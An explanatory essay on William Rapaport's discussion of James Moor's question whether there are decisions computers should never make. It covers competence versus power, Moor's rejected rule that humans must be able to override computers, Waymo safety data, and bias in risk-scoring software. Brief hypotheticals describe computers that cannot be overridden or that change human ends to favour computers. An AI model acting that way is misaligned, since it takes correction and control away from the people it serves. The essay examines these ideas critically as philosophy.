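# William Rapaport on whether there are decisions computers should never make

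## Moor's question and what it means for a computer to decide

Computer ethics deals with how people should design and use computers. One of its older questions is whether people should keep some decisions away from computers, however good computers become at making them. The philosopher James Moor (1979), of Dartmouth College, took up the question in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, when a few programs could play checkers or advise doctors on antibiotics. Moor thought that computers might someday become "full-fledged decision makers" on matters of human welfare, and that decision making gave them their greatest potential for controlling people's lives. He limited the question to ordinary electronic and mechanical computers that are not persons, to set aside questions of civil rights.

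William J. Rapaport, a computer scientist who has a doctorate in philosophy and used to be a philosophy professor, assigned Moor's paper in the Philosophy of Computer Science course that he created at the University at Buffalo in 2004. He taught the course until 2010 and later turned his lecture notes into a textbook, *Philosophy of Computer Science: An Introduction to the Issues and the Literature* (2023). Chapter 17 discusses Moor's question. Rapaport also maintains a companion website, *Online Resources to accompany Philosophy of Computer Science* (2023), which he last updated in July 2026.

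Computer ethics already had its own courses and textbooks in 2004. In *Philosophy of Computer Science*, an article about his course for the journal *Teaching Philosophy*, Rapaport (2005) says that he chose two issues "not often covered in such courses or books": Moor's question and whether we should build artificial intelligences. His reading list for the topic, the University at Buffalo's *Computer Ethics* page, has ten entries for students to read in contrast to Moor, from a newspaper article about an air crash to a story by Isaac Asimov. In Section 17.1 of his 2023 book, Rapaport recalls that few people discussed trust in computers' decisions when he first taught the course, and says that self-driving cars and machine learning have since made the issue more pressing. Before turning to the ethics, he asks what a decision is and whether computers make any.

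### Kinds of decision

Section 17.2 roughly defines a decision as a choice from several alternatives, usually for some reason. The word "usually" allows for arbitrary choices, which Rapaport also counts as decisions, such as flipping a coin to choose between going to the movies and staying home to watch television. He also counts solving a logical or mathematical problem. Working out whether 221 is a prime number, for example, means choosing between yes and no, and a calculation settles the choice (it is not prime, since 13 × 17 = 221). A third kind of decision comes from weighing pros and cons, as when a chess player compares several moves and picks the one that seems best. Rapaport's first answer is that computers make all three kinds of decision. A computer can easily make an arbitrary choice for us, and it decides something whenever it solves a mathematical problem. Programs for checkers,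 chess and Go evaluate alternative moves well enough to beat human world champions.

Moor distinguishes two senses of "making a decision". In the narrow sense, it means selecting a course of action, however the selection comes about. A person who picks any card during a card trick has made a decision in this sense. In the broad sense, it means finding out what the possible courses of action are, evaluating them, and selecting one based on that evaluation.

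The two schemes do not match exactly. Rapaport sorts decisions by how someone reaches them, while Moor distinguishes two meanings of the same phrase, and every decision in the broad sense includes one in the narrow sense. A coin toss is a decision only in the narrow sense, and a considered chess move is one in both. Calculation is harder to classify because it involves a process, often a long one, but nobody testing 221 for factors weighs the merits of "yes" and "no". The dispute over computers is mostly about weighing alternatives. Hardly anyone would deny that a computer can settle a question as a coin toss does, and a sceptic can accept this while insisting that computers never decide anything in the broad sense.

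### Samuel's checkers program

Moor answers that sceptic with a checkers program by the computer scientist A. L. Samuel. Checkers was a good test because a computer could not win by brute calculation. When Samuel wrote, nobody had an algorithm that guaranteed a win or a draw, and he estimated that exploring every path through a game would involve about 10^40 choices of move. At three choices per billionth of a second, that would take 10^21 centuries.

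So the program did something closer to what human players do. On its turn it looked a few moves ahead along the possible lines of play and gave a score to the board positions it would reach. The score was a polynomial, a weighted sum in which each term stood for some feature of the game, such as a configuration of pieces and squares. In its simplest form:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Here each p measures one feature of the position, and each w is that feature's weight. As an invented example, suppose the program looks at only two features, its lead in pieces (weight 4) and its lead in central squares (weight 1). Move A leads to a position with one extra piece but two fewer central squares, which scores 4 − 2 = 2. Move B leaves the pieces level and gains three central squares, which scores 3, so the program plays B.

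The program also changed its own weights. Over many games, some against itself, it adjusted the weights and tried different features from a stockpile, and so found which ones mattered. If experience raised the weight on pieces in the example from 4 to 6, move A would score 4 and move B still 3, so the program would now play A in the same position. The real program started as a poor player and improved until it beat a human champion.

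For Moor this is "a paradigm of decision making" in the broad sense. The computer analyzes its situation, discovers what it can do, evaluates the options and selects one. He doesn't think its use of a polynomial counts against this, since a human player could choose moves the same way, only much more slowly.

### Whose decision is it?

Robin K. Hill, a philosopher and computer scientist at the University of Wyoming, thinks that this way of talking is a mistake. In Section 17.2, Rapaport quotes Hill's *Articulation of Decision Responsibility*, a May 2018 post on the *Communications of the ACM* blog: "The program implements decisions made elsewhere." One of Hill's examples is COMPAS, software that scores the risk that an offender will commit another crime. People say that COMPAS "decides" that one offender is more dangerous than another. Hill thinks they should say that the first offender scores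 higher on factors that the company's staff selected, quantified and ranked in advance. Likewise, a trading program that sells a stock after its price falls by a set percentage is carrying out a decision that someone made earlier, without knowing what the market would look like that day.

Hill's main argument is that a program never makes a choice that its code does not determine. It assigns values, evaluates expressions and jumps from one instruction to another, and even its "random" numbers come from a fixed procedure. (She leaves quantum computing aside.) She then considers apparent counterexamples. Programmers may not foresee what a complicated set of conditions will produce, but the result still follows logically from what they wrote. Trading programs may interact in ways that nobody expected, but that does not show that a new agent has appeared. Deep learning is a harder case because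 no one can trace the output to a readable rule. Even there, Hill says, designers chose which inputs the system should learn to match with which outputs, or planned to look for regularities already in the data.

Rapaport grants that Hill is right "to a large extent", since a human programmer initially determines how a computer makes its decisions, and programmers' errors can end up in their programs. But he argues that when the computer acts, it responds to the situation at that moment without further instructions from the programmer, and often has no way to get them. He cites the biologist Richard Dawkins, who calls it a misconception that a guided missile must be under its designers' immediate control because they built it, or that computers do not really play chess because they only do what an operator tells them. Dawkins says the programmer can set the computer up as well as possible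 beforehand, but the computer "is on its own" once the game begins.

Hill knows that the trader is not in the room when the program sells. Her point is that the deciding happened earlier, so the programmer's absence does not by itself refute her. For a rule as simple as "sell after a fall of so many percent", she seems to be right, because a person chose the rule and the market only supplied the number that triggered it. Rapaport's reply is stronger for a program like Samuel's. Samuel chose the stockpile of features, the method of learning and the aim of winning, but he did not choose the weights the program ended up with, and he need not have seen the position in which it used them. Somebody decided to build a machine that finds good moves, but deciding to play this move now is a different decision. If the program did not make that decision, nobody did, and it is odd to say that a move chosen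 by comparing alternatives was never decided on.

Hill can still reply that a process is not a choice if code and data determine its outcome in advance. But neither Rapaport's definition nor Moor's requires a choice to be undetermined, and human choices might not meet that requirement. Many philosophers hold that a person can truly choose even if causes determine the outcome. The disagreement is therefore partly about what the word "decision" means.

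Hill also wants to avoid any verb that implies "active mental function". Moor had already considered a related objection, that a decision has to be conscious. He replies that much human deciding is not. People choose food and clothes without any idea why, and companies pay for market research to find out what sways them. A driver in heavy traffic makes many complicated decisions while thinking about something else. These examples show that a particular decision can be unconscious, but they all involve people who are conscious much of the time and could have attended to the choice. They are weaker evidence about a machine that is never conscious of anything. Moor's conclusion that consciousness is not essential to deciding depends on extending the point to such a machine, and he does not argue for that step separately.

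### Competence and the power to decide

Moor thinks that a computer can be the one that decides even when people are using it to make the decision. In his view, the objection that computers do not make decisions, and that humans only use computers to make them, confuses the ability to make decisions with the power to make them. Power requires the right position and authority. Many people may have the ability to make a US president's decisions, but only one person at a time has the power, which comes from an election under the Constitution. Voters in a sense use the president to make decisions for them, but the president still makes decisions. People can hand decision-making power to a computer in the same way.

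Moor defines competence as the ability to perform at a given level of accomplishment. Competence and power can each exist without the other. A program that diagnosed a disease better than any doctor would have competence but no power if doctors were free to ignore its advice. The crude trading rule has the power to sell real shares but very little competence. So showing that computers are good at some kind of decision does not settle whether anyone should let their choices take effect.

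Moor treats a computer's competence at a given task as an empirical question. Logic does set one limit, because no general-purpose computer can solve the halting problem, which is to decide correctly, for every possible program, whether it will eventually halt or run forever. But this limit seems to bind humans too, and Moor suspects that computers would judge complicated cases better than people, so what matters is how the two compare. He thought that both sides of the debate in his day had claimed more than the evidence supported. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of artificial intelligence, had predicted in 1958 that machines would handle the same range of problems as the human mind "in the visible future". The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had concluded in 1972 that significant further progress was extremely unlikely. Rapaport agrees with Moor and concludes that most claims that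 computers cannot do something are best treated as research problems, and that people should try to build computers that can.

Computers have only the power that people give them, so no experiment could settle the question of power in the same way. Rapaport observes that people typically give computers this power when a decision involves a lot of data or has to be made quickly and automatically. He therefore restates Moor's question as which areas of life computers should control and which people should keep for themselves. Moor had said much the same: "To delegate decision making power is to delegate control."

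Hill's objection still applies here, too. In a follow-up post, Hill separates the "i-algorithm", the bare procedure, which she considers no more prejudiced than a can opener, from the "j-algorithm", the whole package that scores loan applications and parole requests. People shape the package's competence by choosing which features it draws on, which data go into it and how it ranks the results. They give it power by choosing where to deploy it and what to do with its output. These remain human choices even when the program later meets a case its makers never imagined. Hill warns that saying "the algorithm decided" gives an excuse to everyone who developed, sold, selected or accepted the system.

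Moor also has the opposite practical worry, that people who refuse to say that computers decide will underestimate how much control they have given up. The two worries are compatible. A lender can admit that its software rejected an applicant whom no employee considered, and also that its own staff chose the criteria and let the software make the final decision.

The human choices inside a program also raise a problem for Moor's own answer to his question, which is that computers should never decide what our basic goals and values should be. The computer ethicist Deborah G. Johnson (2025), in *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'*, doubts that anyone could follow such a rule, because values are already intertwined with how computers make decisions.

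## Moor's answer: three rejected rules and one prohibition

Moor answers that people should first find out which decisions computers can make competently at a given time, and then ask whether human values give people a reason to keep making some of those decisions themselves. The first step relies on his view that competence is an empirical matter. In 1979 he added that nobody yet knew, for most intellectual activities, whether computers would ever match humans. Evidence has since settled many of those cases, but his view of competence does not depend on when he wrote.

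A program's competence at one task may be poor evidence of its competence at another. One of Moor's examples is DENDRAL, a program that worked out the structure of molecules from mass spectrometer data. It was comparable to the best human experts on certain families of molecules, but it was a novice or worse on most of chemistry.

The demand for evidence also applies to people who trust computers too readily. Moor imagines a company spokesman who announces that a computer has decided on a 20% layoff, when the computer has only worked out which 20% of the employees have the least seniority. Moor thinks "the computer says so" should carry no weight until somebody has rigorously tested the computer's competence at the decision in question.

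### Weizenbaum's outsider

The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum thought that no such test could settle the matter. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he granted that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgments, and may sometimes reach "correct" ones. But he held that they would always and necessarily do so "on bases no human being should be willing to accept". He thought computers were outsiders to human affairs, as a visitor can be to a foreign culture, and that their intelligence must always be alien to human concerns. He called the very question of what a judge knows that we cannot tell a computer "a monstrous obscenity".

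Moor replies that Weizenbaum confuses a lack of information with a lack of competence. A doctor from elsewhere may make better medical decisions for an isolated community than any of its members, and a computer that never catches a bacterial infection may still make very good decisions about treating one. Moor also finds the word "bases" unclear. It could mean the computer's internal workings or the justifications it could offer, and Weizenbaum has not shown that either must be unacceptable. Moor thinks a computer judge could conceivably cite detailed precedents or even produce a superb theory of justice, though he does not predict that one will.

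That is enough to refute "always and necessarily", but a milder form of the objection still stands. The doctor and the community both want the patient to recover, so they can agree afterwards on whether the treatment worked. A judge passing sentence has to balance punishment, mercy and public safety, and a defendant might reasonably want this done by somebody who could also go to prison. Passing a test of competence would not settle the defendant's complaint, which is about who has the power. Moor leaves room for this complaint, since he accepts that there may be good reasons to deny outsiders the power to make some decisions.

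In Section 17.8 of his 2023 book, Rapaport adapts the example of the doctor, which Moor used to show that an outsider can be competent. Rapaport imagines a very superstitious group that makes poor medical decisions as a result, and asks whether a modern physician's "outsider" medicine should not take precedence. He uses the example to ask why anyone competent to make a decision should not also have the power to make it. The example does not show that competence is enough to justify that power. Most people would agree that the physician knows better, but many would also say that an adult patient may refuse the treatment.

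Rapaport also asks whether computers' immunity to human diseases means that they lack the empathy to recommend treatments. He leaves the question open, although in Section 17.2 he allows that some decisions may need an empathy that no program could have. In the same passage he notes that being an outsider has an advantage, because letter-writing campaigns and parades are unlikely to sway a computer.

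### Three rules that fail

Moor considers three simple rules for limiting computers if they become competent to make a wide range of important decisions. He calls the rules "dubious maxims" and rejects each by describing a case in which people would do better to break it.

The first rule is that computers should never make decisions that humans want to make. People enjoy making many of the decisions that affect their lives, and they value the freedom to do so. A computer might be able to choose which shoe someone puts on first, but the intrusion would make that person's life worse for no benefit. Moor's counterexample is a computer whose diagnoses and treatment plans would save many more lives and prevent much more suffering than human ones. There would be a powerful moral argument for letting it decide, even if humans wanted to make those decisions themselves.

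Moor next rejects the rule that computers should never make decisions that humans can make more competently. Some work, such as certain factory jobs and long space voyages, is so boring, slow or dangerous that sparing people from it is worth some loss of quality. The rule does seem sensible for life-or-death medical decisions, where people want the more competent decision maker.

These two counterexamples show that competence is neither enough to justify handing over a decision nor always necessary. The shoe-choosing computer is competent but should still be left out of the decision, and the factory computer may be the right choice even if it is worse than a person. Moor still treats freedom, pleasure and competence as important, but other considerations can outweigh any of them in a particular case.

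The last rule is that computers should never make any decisions that humans cannot override. Moor thinks it seems the most reasonable of the three, especially to anyone who has read stories in which computers enslave people. He objects with an imagined case in which accidents kill tens of thousands of people and injure hundreds of thousands when humans drive. When computers drive, traffic moves more efficiently and deaths, injuries and damage fall substantially, but the accident rate soars when humans override the computers' decisions. Moor concludes that there would then be "a persuasive moral and prudential argument" for letting the computers drive and not allowing humans to override them.

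### Driverless cars and the right to override

Part of this imagined case is now real. Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. By the end of June 2026 they had driven 271.3 million miles and, according to Waymo, had 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles. That is 82% lower than the company's benchmark of 3.77 for human drivers. At the benchmark rate, human drivers would have had 841 more such crashes over the same distance.

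The benchmark covers the kinds of roads the taxis used, except freeways. Waymo adjusted it for the parts of each city where its cars drove most, and raised the human figure to account for the roughly one-third of injury crashes that are not reported to the police. Waymo accepts that no perfect comparison exists.

Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) reached a similar result for an earlier period, 2021 to 2024, in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Over about 50 million driverless miles, the cars had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers and 68% fewer crashes of the kind that people would normally report to the police. The second figure ranged from 76% fewer in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. The researchers had to rely on mileage figures that Waymo supplied voluntarily.

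These results are good evidence for Moor's supposition that computers can drive more safely than people, at least on city streets, but they are no evidence for his supposition about overrides, because they compare driverless cars with cars that people drove. Testing the effect of overrides would require comparing computer-driven cars that humans can override with ones they cannot.

An invented example shows why the difference matters. Suppose the computers in a fleet of cars would make 100 dangerous mistakes a year if nobody intervened. Passengers who can override them prevent 60 of those mistakes but cause 70 new ones by taking over when the car was right. The total rises to 110, so a ban on overrides would make the roads safer. If the passengers caused only 20 new mistakes, the total would fall to 60, and a ban would do harm. The computers are equally good in both versions, so nobody could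 tell from a safety record for driverless cars whether a ban would help.

Moor's argument requires that the human interventions themselves make things worse. Finding that many overrides end in crashes would not be enough to show this, because people tend to take over when something already looks wrong. Crashes would therefore be common after overrides even if the overrides prevented more crashes than they caused.

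The taxis also compiled their record with human help available. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, points out in Sataua's *Fortune* article *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) that remote staff can step in when a car has trouble. "It is not autonomous driving," Reimer says. He adds that the software keeps changing, so the cars on the road today may differ from those that drove many of the recorded miles.

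A computer can also do well on average but badly in particular situations. On November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on a freeway near San Francisco. Another car had tried to get around highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. Six days later California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety", and Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets. According to Waymo, the incidents caused no collisions or injuries. In situations like these, a person on the spot might still know better than the computer, and defenders of the right to override would want a person to be able to act.

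Some evidence on the other side comes from IIHS, which warns that when driver-assistance systems need a human ready to take over at all times, the monotony wears down people's attention and many drivers trust the technology too much. That is a reason to doubt that a bored passenger would make a good safeguard. But Moor's case depends on drivers who step in and cause a crash, not on drivers who fail to step in. Rapaport's course reading list includes a real example of a harmful override, a 2002 collision between two aircraft after a pilot followed a human controller instead of a computer, which Rapaport calls a case study of "Moor's problem". The collision shows that an override can be disastrous, but not how often overrides do more harm than good.

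None of this refutes Moor, because his conclusion is conditional. If human overrides made driving much more dangerous, the rule against decisions that humans cannot override would lead to more deaths, and that possibility is enough to defeat a rule containing the word "never". Anyone who wanted to ban overrides on real roads would still have to show that they make driving much more dangerous there. Even then, the ban would cover only decisions made at the wheel. California's regulators, for example, could take the cars off the freeway even though they could not have reversed a lane change.

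### The one prohibition

Moor himself regards computer decision making "instrumentally". He thinks people should ask, in each situation, whether using a computer would serve their goals and values better than the alternatives. The answer depends on how competent the computer is and on the other consequences of using it, both of which need to be investigated.

This approach takes the goals and values as given. From that, Moor draws the only "never" he accepts, which is that computers should never decide what our basic goals and values should be, or which of them should have priority. His reasoning runs as follows:

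1. People direct and judge their actions by basic goals and values, such as promoting human life and happiness, reducing suffering, and searching for truth and understanding.
2. These are ultimate, so by definition there are no further goals or values by which to evaluate them.
3. People want computers to work for human ends.
4. A computer that could decide basic goals and values might change those ends. It might promote the welfare of computers at the expense of humans, for example, or treat inconsistency as the mark of good reasoning.
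5. Therefore people should prohibit computers from deciding them.

The claim that nothing lies beyond ultimate ends explains why Moor's usual test fails here. Suppose a computer put its own kind's welfare above ours. The change would be a disaster by the old values but a success by the new ones. Looking at results could settle a dispute about a medical program, but not this one, because the disagreement is about which results count as good.

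But nobody can test whether humans are competent to choose ultimate ends either, so this difficulty cannot by itself explain why Moor singles out computers. His prohibition depends on the premise that computers are supposed to serve our ends. A tool that replaced its users' purposes with others would no longer be their tool, however admirable the new purposes were.

One may also doubt that people have no way to evaluate their basic values. Someone who prizes both truth and happiness may discover that the two conflict, and may rank them differently after considering how much of one they must give up for the other. A computer could be very useful in finding such conflicts, and Moor's rule would allow that as long as people decided what to do about them.

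Moor thinks the prohibition leaves computers with a great deal to do, because basic values stay fairly constant and humans rarely decide to change them.

In Section 17.8, Rapaport reports Moor's view that computers should help us reach our goals but not change them. He asks, "But why not?" and considers the answer that computers are not persons and so cannot be legally or morally responsible for their decisions. He then questions this answer by asking what would follow if artificial intelligence succeeded, and by noting that the law treats corporations as persons for many purposes.

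Moor does not base the prohibition on computers' lack of moral responsibility, which he discusses separately, after he has finished with the prohibition. Lack of responsibility could not support the prohibition anyway. On Moor's view, computers bear no moral responsibility for any of their decisions, so this objection would also rule out the medical and driving decisions he is willing to let them make.

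The difference affects what could overturn the rule. If the rule rested on responsibility, a computer that became a responsible person might earn the right to choose our values. On Moor's reasoning, that would not be enough, because even a responsible human stranger has no right to replace other people's ultimate ends. Moor restricts his question to computers that are not persons, so he doesn't have to consider this case, but his premise about human ends would apply to it too.

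Rapaport's example of the superstitious group suggests a harder version of "But why not?". If a physician's medicine should take precedence over superstition, perhaps a wise computer's values should take precedence over those of a cruel society. Moor's answer is that the physician and the group both want sick people to get well, so evidence can show that the physician's methods work better. A society that valued conquest above human life would not share the goal by which an outsider judged it. The outsider could still think the society wrong, and even try to stop it, but could not present the change as a better way to get what the society already wanted. This explains why the case for trusting an expert about means does not carry over to ends, though it does not prove that the society's values deserve protection.

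When Rapaport described the course in 2005, he left out Moor's one prohibition. He credited Moor with the view that "there are no decisions computers shouldn't make", provided that computers have a better track record than people, who remain free to accept or reject the computers' decisions. A sympathetic reader could say that the track-record condition covers the prohibition, since no one could build up a record of correctly choosing ultimate ends, but Rapaport does not make that connection. The condition also fits badly with Moor's discussion of the rejected rules, where a computer with a worse record than humans might still be the better choice for dull or dangerous work.

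### Values inside ordinary decisions

Moor's scheme requires people to settle the ends and computers to find the means. Johnson's objection in the journal *Minds and Machines* threatens this division. If values are intertwined with computer decision making, ordinary decisions about means may already involve choices about ends.

An invented example shows how this could happen. A computer decides which of two patients gets a hospital's only free intensive-care bed. The bed would raise patient A's chance of survival by 40 percentage points, and A would live about 10 more years after recovering. It would raise patient B's chance by 25 points, and B would live about 30 more years. If the computer counts lives, giving the bed to A saves 0.40 lives on average and giving it to B saves 0.25, so A gets the bed. If it counts years of life, A's expected gain is 0.40 × 10 = 4 years and B's is 0.25 × 30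 = 7.5 years, so B gets it.

Both measures are ways of promoting human life, which comes first in Moor's list of basic values. Neither that value nor any medical fact determines which measure to use. Yet the computer cannot choose a patient without some way of ranking the patients.

Moor could reply that humans chose the measure and the computer only does the multiplication. This is a good reply if the hospital's governing board debated the matter and told the programmers to count years of life, because people would then have set the priorities among their values, as Moor already says they must.

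The reply is weaker if a programmer picked the measure because the data were easy to get, without noticing that it would decide who lived. A human still made the choice, so the computer has not broken Moor's rule. But the rule was supposed to keep computers working for *our* ends, and the hospital's patients, doctors and board had no say in those ends.

It is weakest if the computer learned to rank patients from thousands of past admissions. Doctors made those admissions for many different reasons, and the computer may weigh chances of survival against remaining years in a way that no doctor ever did. Samuel's checkers program also found its own weights, but Samuel had set winning as the aim, and anyone could check whether the new weights won more games. The hospital has no agreed aim against which to check what the computer learned. People made a choice about values when they decided to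 imitate past practice, but nobody chose the particular weighting that resulted.

Moor might then ask people to find out what balance the computer has learned and approve that balance before they use the computer. In a simple case, the hospital could do this by giving the computer a series of imaginary patients like A and B and varying how long B has to live. A computer that counts years would switch from A to B once B had more than 16 years left, since 0.25 × 16 = 4. One that counts lives would never switch. A switch at some other point would show a compromise between the two measures, which the board could accept or reject.

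Such tests make Moor's rule more workable than Johnson's objection suggests, but they also change it. Besides forbidding computers to decide basic values, people would have to look for choices about values inside decisions that seem purely technical. They would probably miss some, because a real hospital's patients differ in far more than two ways.

*What machines shouldn't do* proposes a much broader prohibition. It agrees with Moor that machines should not be in a position to change our values, but argues that they would be in that position whenever they made evaluations. A hospital that followed this advice would not let a computer rank A and B by any measure the computer had worked out for itself. This would be a serious problem for Moor, because the same rule would also exclude the computer judges and psychiatrists whose possible competence he defended against Weizenbaum.

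## Rational decisions and reasons to trust them

Rapaport's students had to evaluate an argument for giving computers more power over important decisions. The course required five one-page position papers. In each, as Rapaport explained in 2005, students judged whether an argument's premises were true and whether the argument was valid, meaning that its conclusion could not be false if all its premises were true. Position Paper 4 dealt with Moor's question, and its argument runs as follows:

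1. Certain computers, running certain programs, can make rational decisions. They can tell whether an argument is valid and how likely its premises are to be true, and they can weigh the pros and cons of different actions to find the best one. Some can diagnose certain diseases, for example, and presumably recommend treatments.
2. Suppose that some of these computers can make decisions and recommendations on certain important matters of human welfare.
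3. Suppose also that they regularly make better recommendations on these matters than human experts do.
4. Therefore, these computers should make decisions on these matters.

Rapaport did not necessarily believe this himself. In his *Position Paper #1 Grading Rubric*, he gave students points for saying clearly whether they agreed with a premise and for giving reasons, and told them it didn't matter which side they took.

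The fault in the argument is in its last step, which moves from what computers can do to what they should do. That step needs an extra premise, such as "Whoever regularly makes better recommendations about something should also make the decisions about it." Premises 2 and 3 are suppositions, so a student who doubts that computers will ever be that good has not found a fault in the argument.

That is false as a general rule. For example, a patient is entitled to refuse the treatment a better-informed physician recommends. The gap is easy to miss because the wording changes from "recommendations" in premise 3 to "decisions" in the conclusion. A computer that only gave advice could satisfy premise 3.

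A more plausible premise is that the better decision maker should decide unless there is a good reason for someone else to do it. The argument then creates a presumption in the computer's favor, and people who want to keep a decision for themselves have to say why. One such reason is the patient's right to refuse treatment, and another would be Moor's prohibition on computers deciding basic goals and values.

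### Deciding by algorithm and deciding rationally

Rapaport makes a more ambitious argument in Section 17.3 of his 2023 book. He treats whether computers ought to make our decisions as equivalent to whether we ought to make them by algorithm. That suggests to him that it is also equivalent to whether we ought to make them rationally. It seems implausible that people shouldn't be rational, so he wonders whether Moor's question has anything to do with computers. Perhaps, he says, the real question is whether there are "decisions that should not be made on a rational basis".

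Rapaport finds some support in a 2004 news report about a common surgical procedure that turned out to have no benefit. A doctor described trying to explain the evidence to patients, who still believed the procedure would save their lives. No computer was involved, so some of the resistance to computers' advice may be resistance to rational advice from anyone.

For the equivalence to hold, every decision made by algorithm would have to be rational, and every rational decision would have to be one that an algorithm could make. The first condition is easy to meet because Rapaport counts an algorithm as rational if people can study how it works or if the program can explain how it reached its decision. A lender's program that rejected everyone whose surname begins with M would be rational in this sense, since anybody could read the rule and the program could cite it in every rejection letter.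 Yet one could plausibly argue against using it. Rapaport's argument needs "rational" to mean something like "based on good reasons", but his definition requires only that the reasons be open to inspection.

Rapaport sees part of this problem. He compares a rational algorithm to a valid argument, which can still have false premises, and notes that the data may be incomplete, statistically wrong or biased. The algorithm's aim can also be bad. A program that schedules factory shifts to maximize output regardless of injuries may calculate perfectly, and people can object to its aim without objecting to rationality.

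The claim that an algorithm could make every rational decision also has difficulties. For some problems no algorithm exists, and for others the algorithm would take longer than the time available. Rapaport's answer is to use a procedure that "satisfices", meaning that it finds a solution near enough to the correct one. Herbert Simon called this "bounded" rationality. This answer deals with slow calculations, but not with good decisions for which nobody has written down a procedure. A teacher who notices that a class is upset and postpones a test may have excellent reasons. Perhaps some algorithm in the teacher's brain produced the decision, but nobody can give that algorithm to a computer before finding out what it is.

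The recasting also leaves out power, since a defendant might want a human judge even if a computer would apply the same sentencing algorithm. Rapaport offers the recasting tentatively and goes on to ask whether the algorithms are rational and how people would find out.

### Track record and justification

In Section 17.6, Rapaport suggests judging a computer's competence the way people judge each other's, by its track record and its justifications. Moor named the same two kinds of evidence in 1979 and also explained when each one matters, an explanation that Rapaport's chapter leaves out.

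Moor first considers how easily people can tell whether a decision was correct. Betting on a horse is a decision under "clear standards", because the horse either wins or it doesn't. After enough bets in varied conditions, people can judge a bettor almost entirely by his track record. It hardly matters that he can't explain how he keeps picking winners, and his reasons are "small consolation" if he keeps losing. In such cases, justifications become important only when the record is missing or people have cause to distrust it.

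Choosing a career is a decision under "fuzzy standards", since it may never be clear whether the choice was correct. Similarly, nobody can count how many of a professor's grades were correct, but a colleague can ask why a particular essay got a B and consider whether the answer makes sense. The fuzzier the standards, the harder it is to establish a track record and the more people have to rely on justifications. Many decisions fall between the extremes of clear and fuzzy standards.

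Even when the standards are clear, a few successes are not enough to establish competence. Samuel's checkers program beat a champion, but Moor says it would need a substantial record against a variety of opponents. Two equally good players would each win about half of their games, excluding draws, so one win proves little. Ten wins in a row would be much stronger evidence, since an equal opponent would lose that many about once in a thousand tries. But the program might have learned only that one opponent's weaknesses.

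Moor's example of a computer working under fuzzy standards is MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on treating bacterial infections. Doctors often have to choose a drug before the laboratory has identified the bacterium, and not all of them are specialists. MYCIN prompted them for laboratory results, allergies, kidney and liver function and the site of the infection, then gave its conclusions about the bacteria and recommended a treatment. It used more than 200 rules, each pairing a set of conditions with a conclusion or action. The rules also let it explain why it needed a piece of information or how it had reached a conclusion, so a doctor could check its advice without knowing its track record.

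In a preliminary evaluation, experts found MYCIN's recommended treatments acceptable in 75% of cases. This figure measures agreement with experts, not how many patients recovered, and Moor points out that experts themselves disagree about some treatments. The 75% is hard to interpret without knowing how often the experts would have accepted one another's recommendations. MYCIN was well behind the experts if that rate was 95%, but about as good as they were if it was also 75%.

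MYCIN's explanations were also least useful to non-specialists, the doctors who most needed its advice. A non-specialist could notice that the program had missed an allergy, but would find it harder to tell whether it had drawn the right conclusion from a laboratory result.

Moor considers a computer's internal workings to be further evidence of its competence. He thinks this evidence is not essential in principle, because people judge each other's competence without looking inside anyone's head. In practice, it can reveal a hidden bug in a program that usually performs well. He sees little use in asking whether a computer decides on the same basis as a human, since a computer that surpassed humans would very likely decide on a different basis. Rapaport agrees that a computer's justifications need not resemble human ones, which may be wrong or illogical.

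### The computer in the desert

Rapaport questions the need for justifications with an example he credits to Weizenbaum's 1976 book, in which a computer turns up in the desert without documentation. If people discover that it reliably solves a certain type of problem, Rapaport sees no reason not to trust it, even if nobody can understand how it works. He then says that decision-making computers should "presumably" be accountable for their decisions, and that knowing their justifications helps with this. He doesn't explain how the two views fit together.

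People can discover that the desert computer is reliable only if they can recognize a success. If it factors large numbers, anyone can multiply the factors to check, but if it grades essays, a thousand grades will not show whether it grades them well. The example assumes clear standards, in Moor's sense, so it can't show that justifications are unnecessary where standards are fuzzy.

A good track record also supports trust only in cases like the ones already tested. Suppose the desert computer has identified edible mushrooms correctly 10,000 times in one forest. In another forest, a poisonous species may have the same color as an edible one. Users would have no warning of this from the computer's record, but they would be careful there if they knew that it relied on color.

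Accountability is a separate reason to want justifications. A track record covers many decisions, but a person affected by a decision usually cares about that one. If a lender's program is right 98% of the time, it makes two mistakes in every hundred decisions, and a rejected applicant cannot tell from that figure whether their own rejection was one of them.

Demanding justifications can do serious harm, though. In Section 17.9, Rapaport quotes the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who asks whether patients would let a favorite doctor rely on intuition instead of a computer system proven to be a hundred times more reliable at finding rare diagnoses. Patients would die if doctors refused to use such a system because it couldn't explain itself. Rapaport also disputes a 2016 editorial in *Nature* that said "intuitive machines" would "demand faith". He argues that a computer's successes are evidence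 that it is trustworthy, just as an axiom's usefulness counts in its favor even though nobody can prove it. He is right about medical diagnosis, at least where later tests can show whether the patient had the disease, but the same reasoning gives much less support to an unexplained prison sentence.

### Bias and black boxes

Rapaport lists four things that can make a computer's decision untrustworthy: the criteria it uses, the test cases a machine-learning program used to develop those criteria, the program itself, and the data about the particular case. A lender's program could go wrong in all four ways. It might penalize people for moving house often, although moving doesn't predict missed payments. It might have learned from past loans that went almost entirely to men. A programming error might make it read monthly incomes as annual ones, and an applicant's file might contain somebody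 else's debts.

For the sake of argument, Rapaport assumes accurate data and a formally verified program, though he calls both big assumptions. Even then, the criteria and the test cases can contain bias that no programmer intended. A system trained mostly on photographs of white people, for instance, will have more trouble recognizing other people's faces.

One of his examples comes from the news organization ProPublica, which investigated software for predicting whether offenders would commit further crimes. The software was twice as likely to wrongly flag black defendants as higher-risk, and twice as likely to wrongly rate white defendants as low-risk. A program can do this and still have the same overall track record for both groups, as these invented figures show:

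| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who did not reoffend | 50 | 50 |
| Of these, wrongly rated high-risk | 20 | 10 |
| People who reoffended | 50 | 50 |
| Of these, wrongly rated low-risk | 10 | 20 |
| Correct ratings | 70 of 100 | 70 of 100 |

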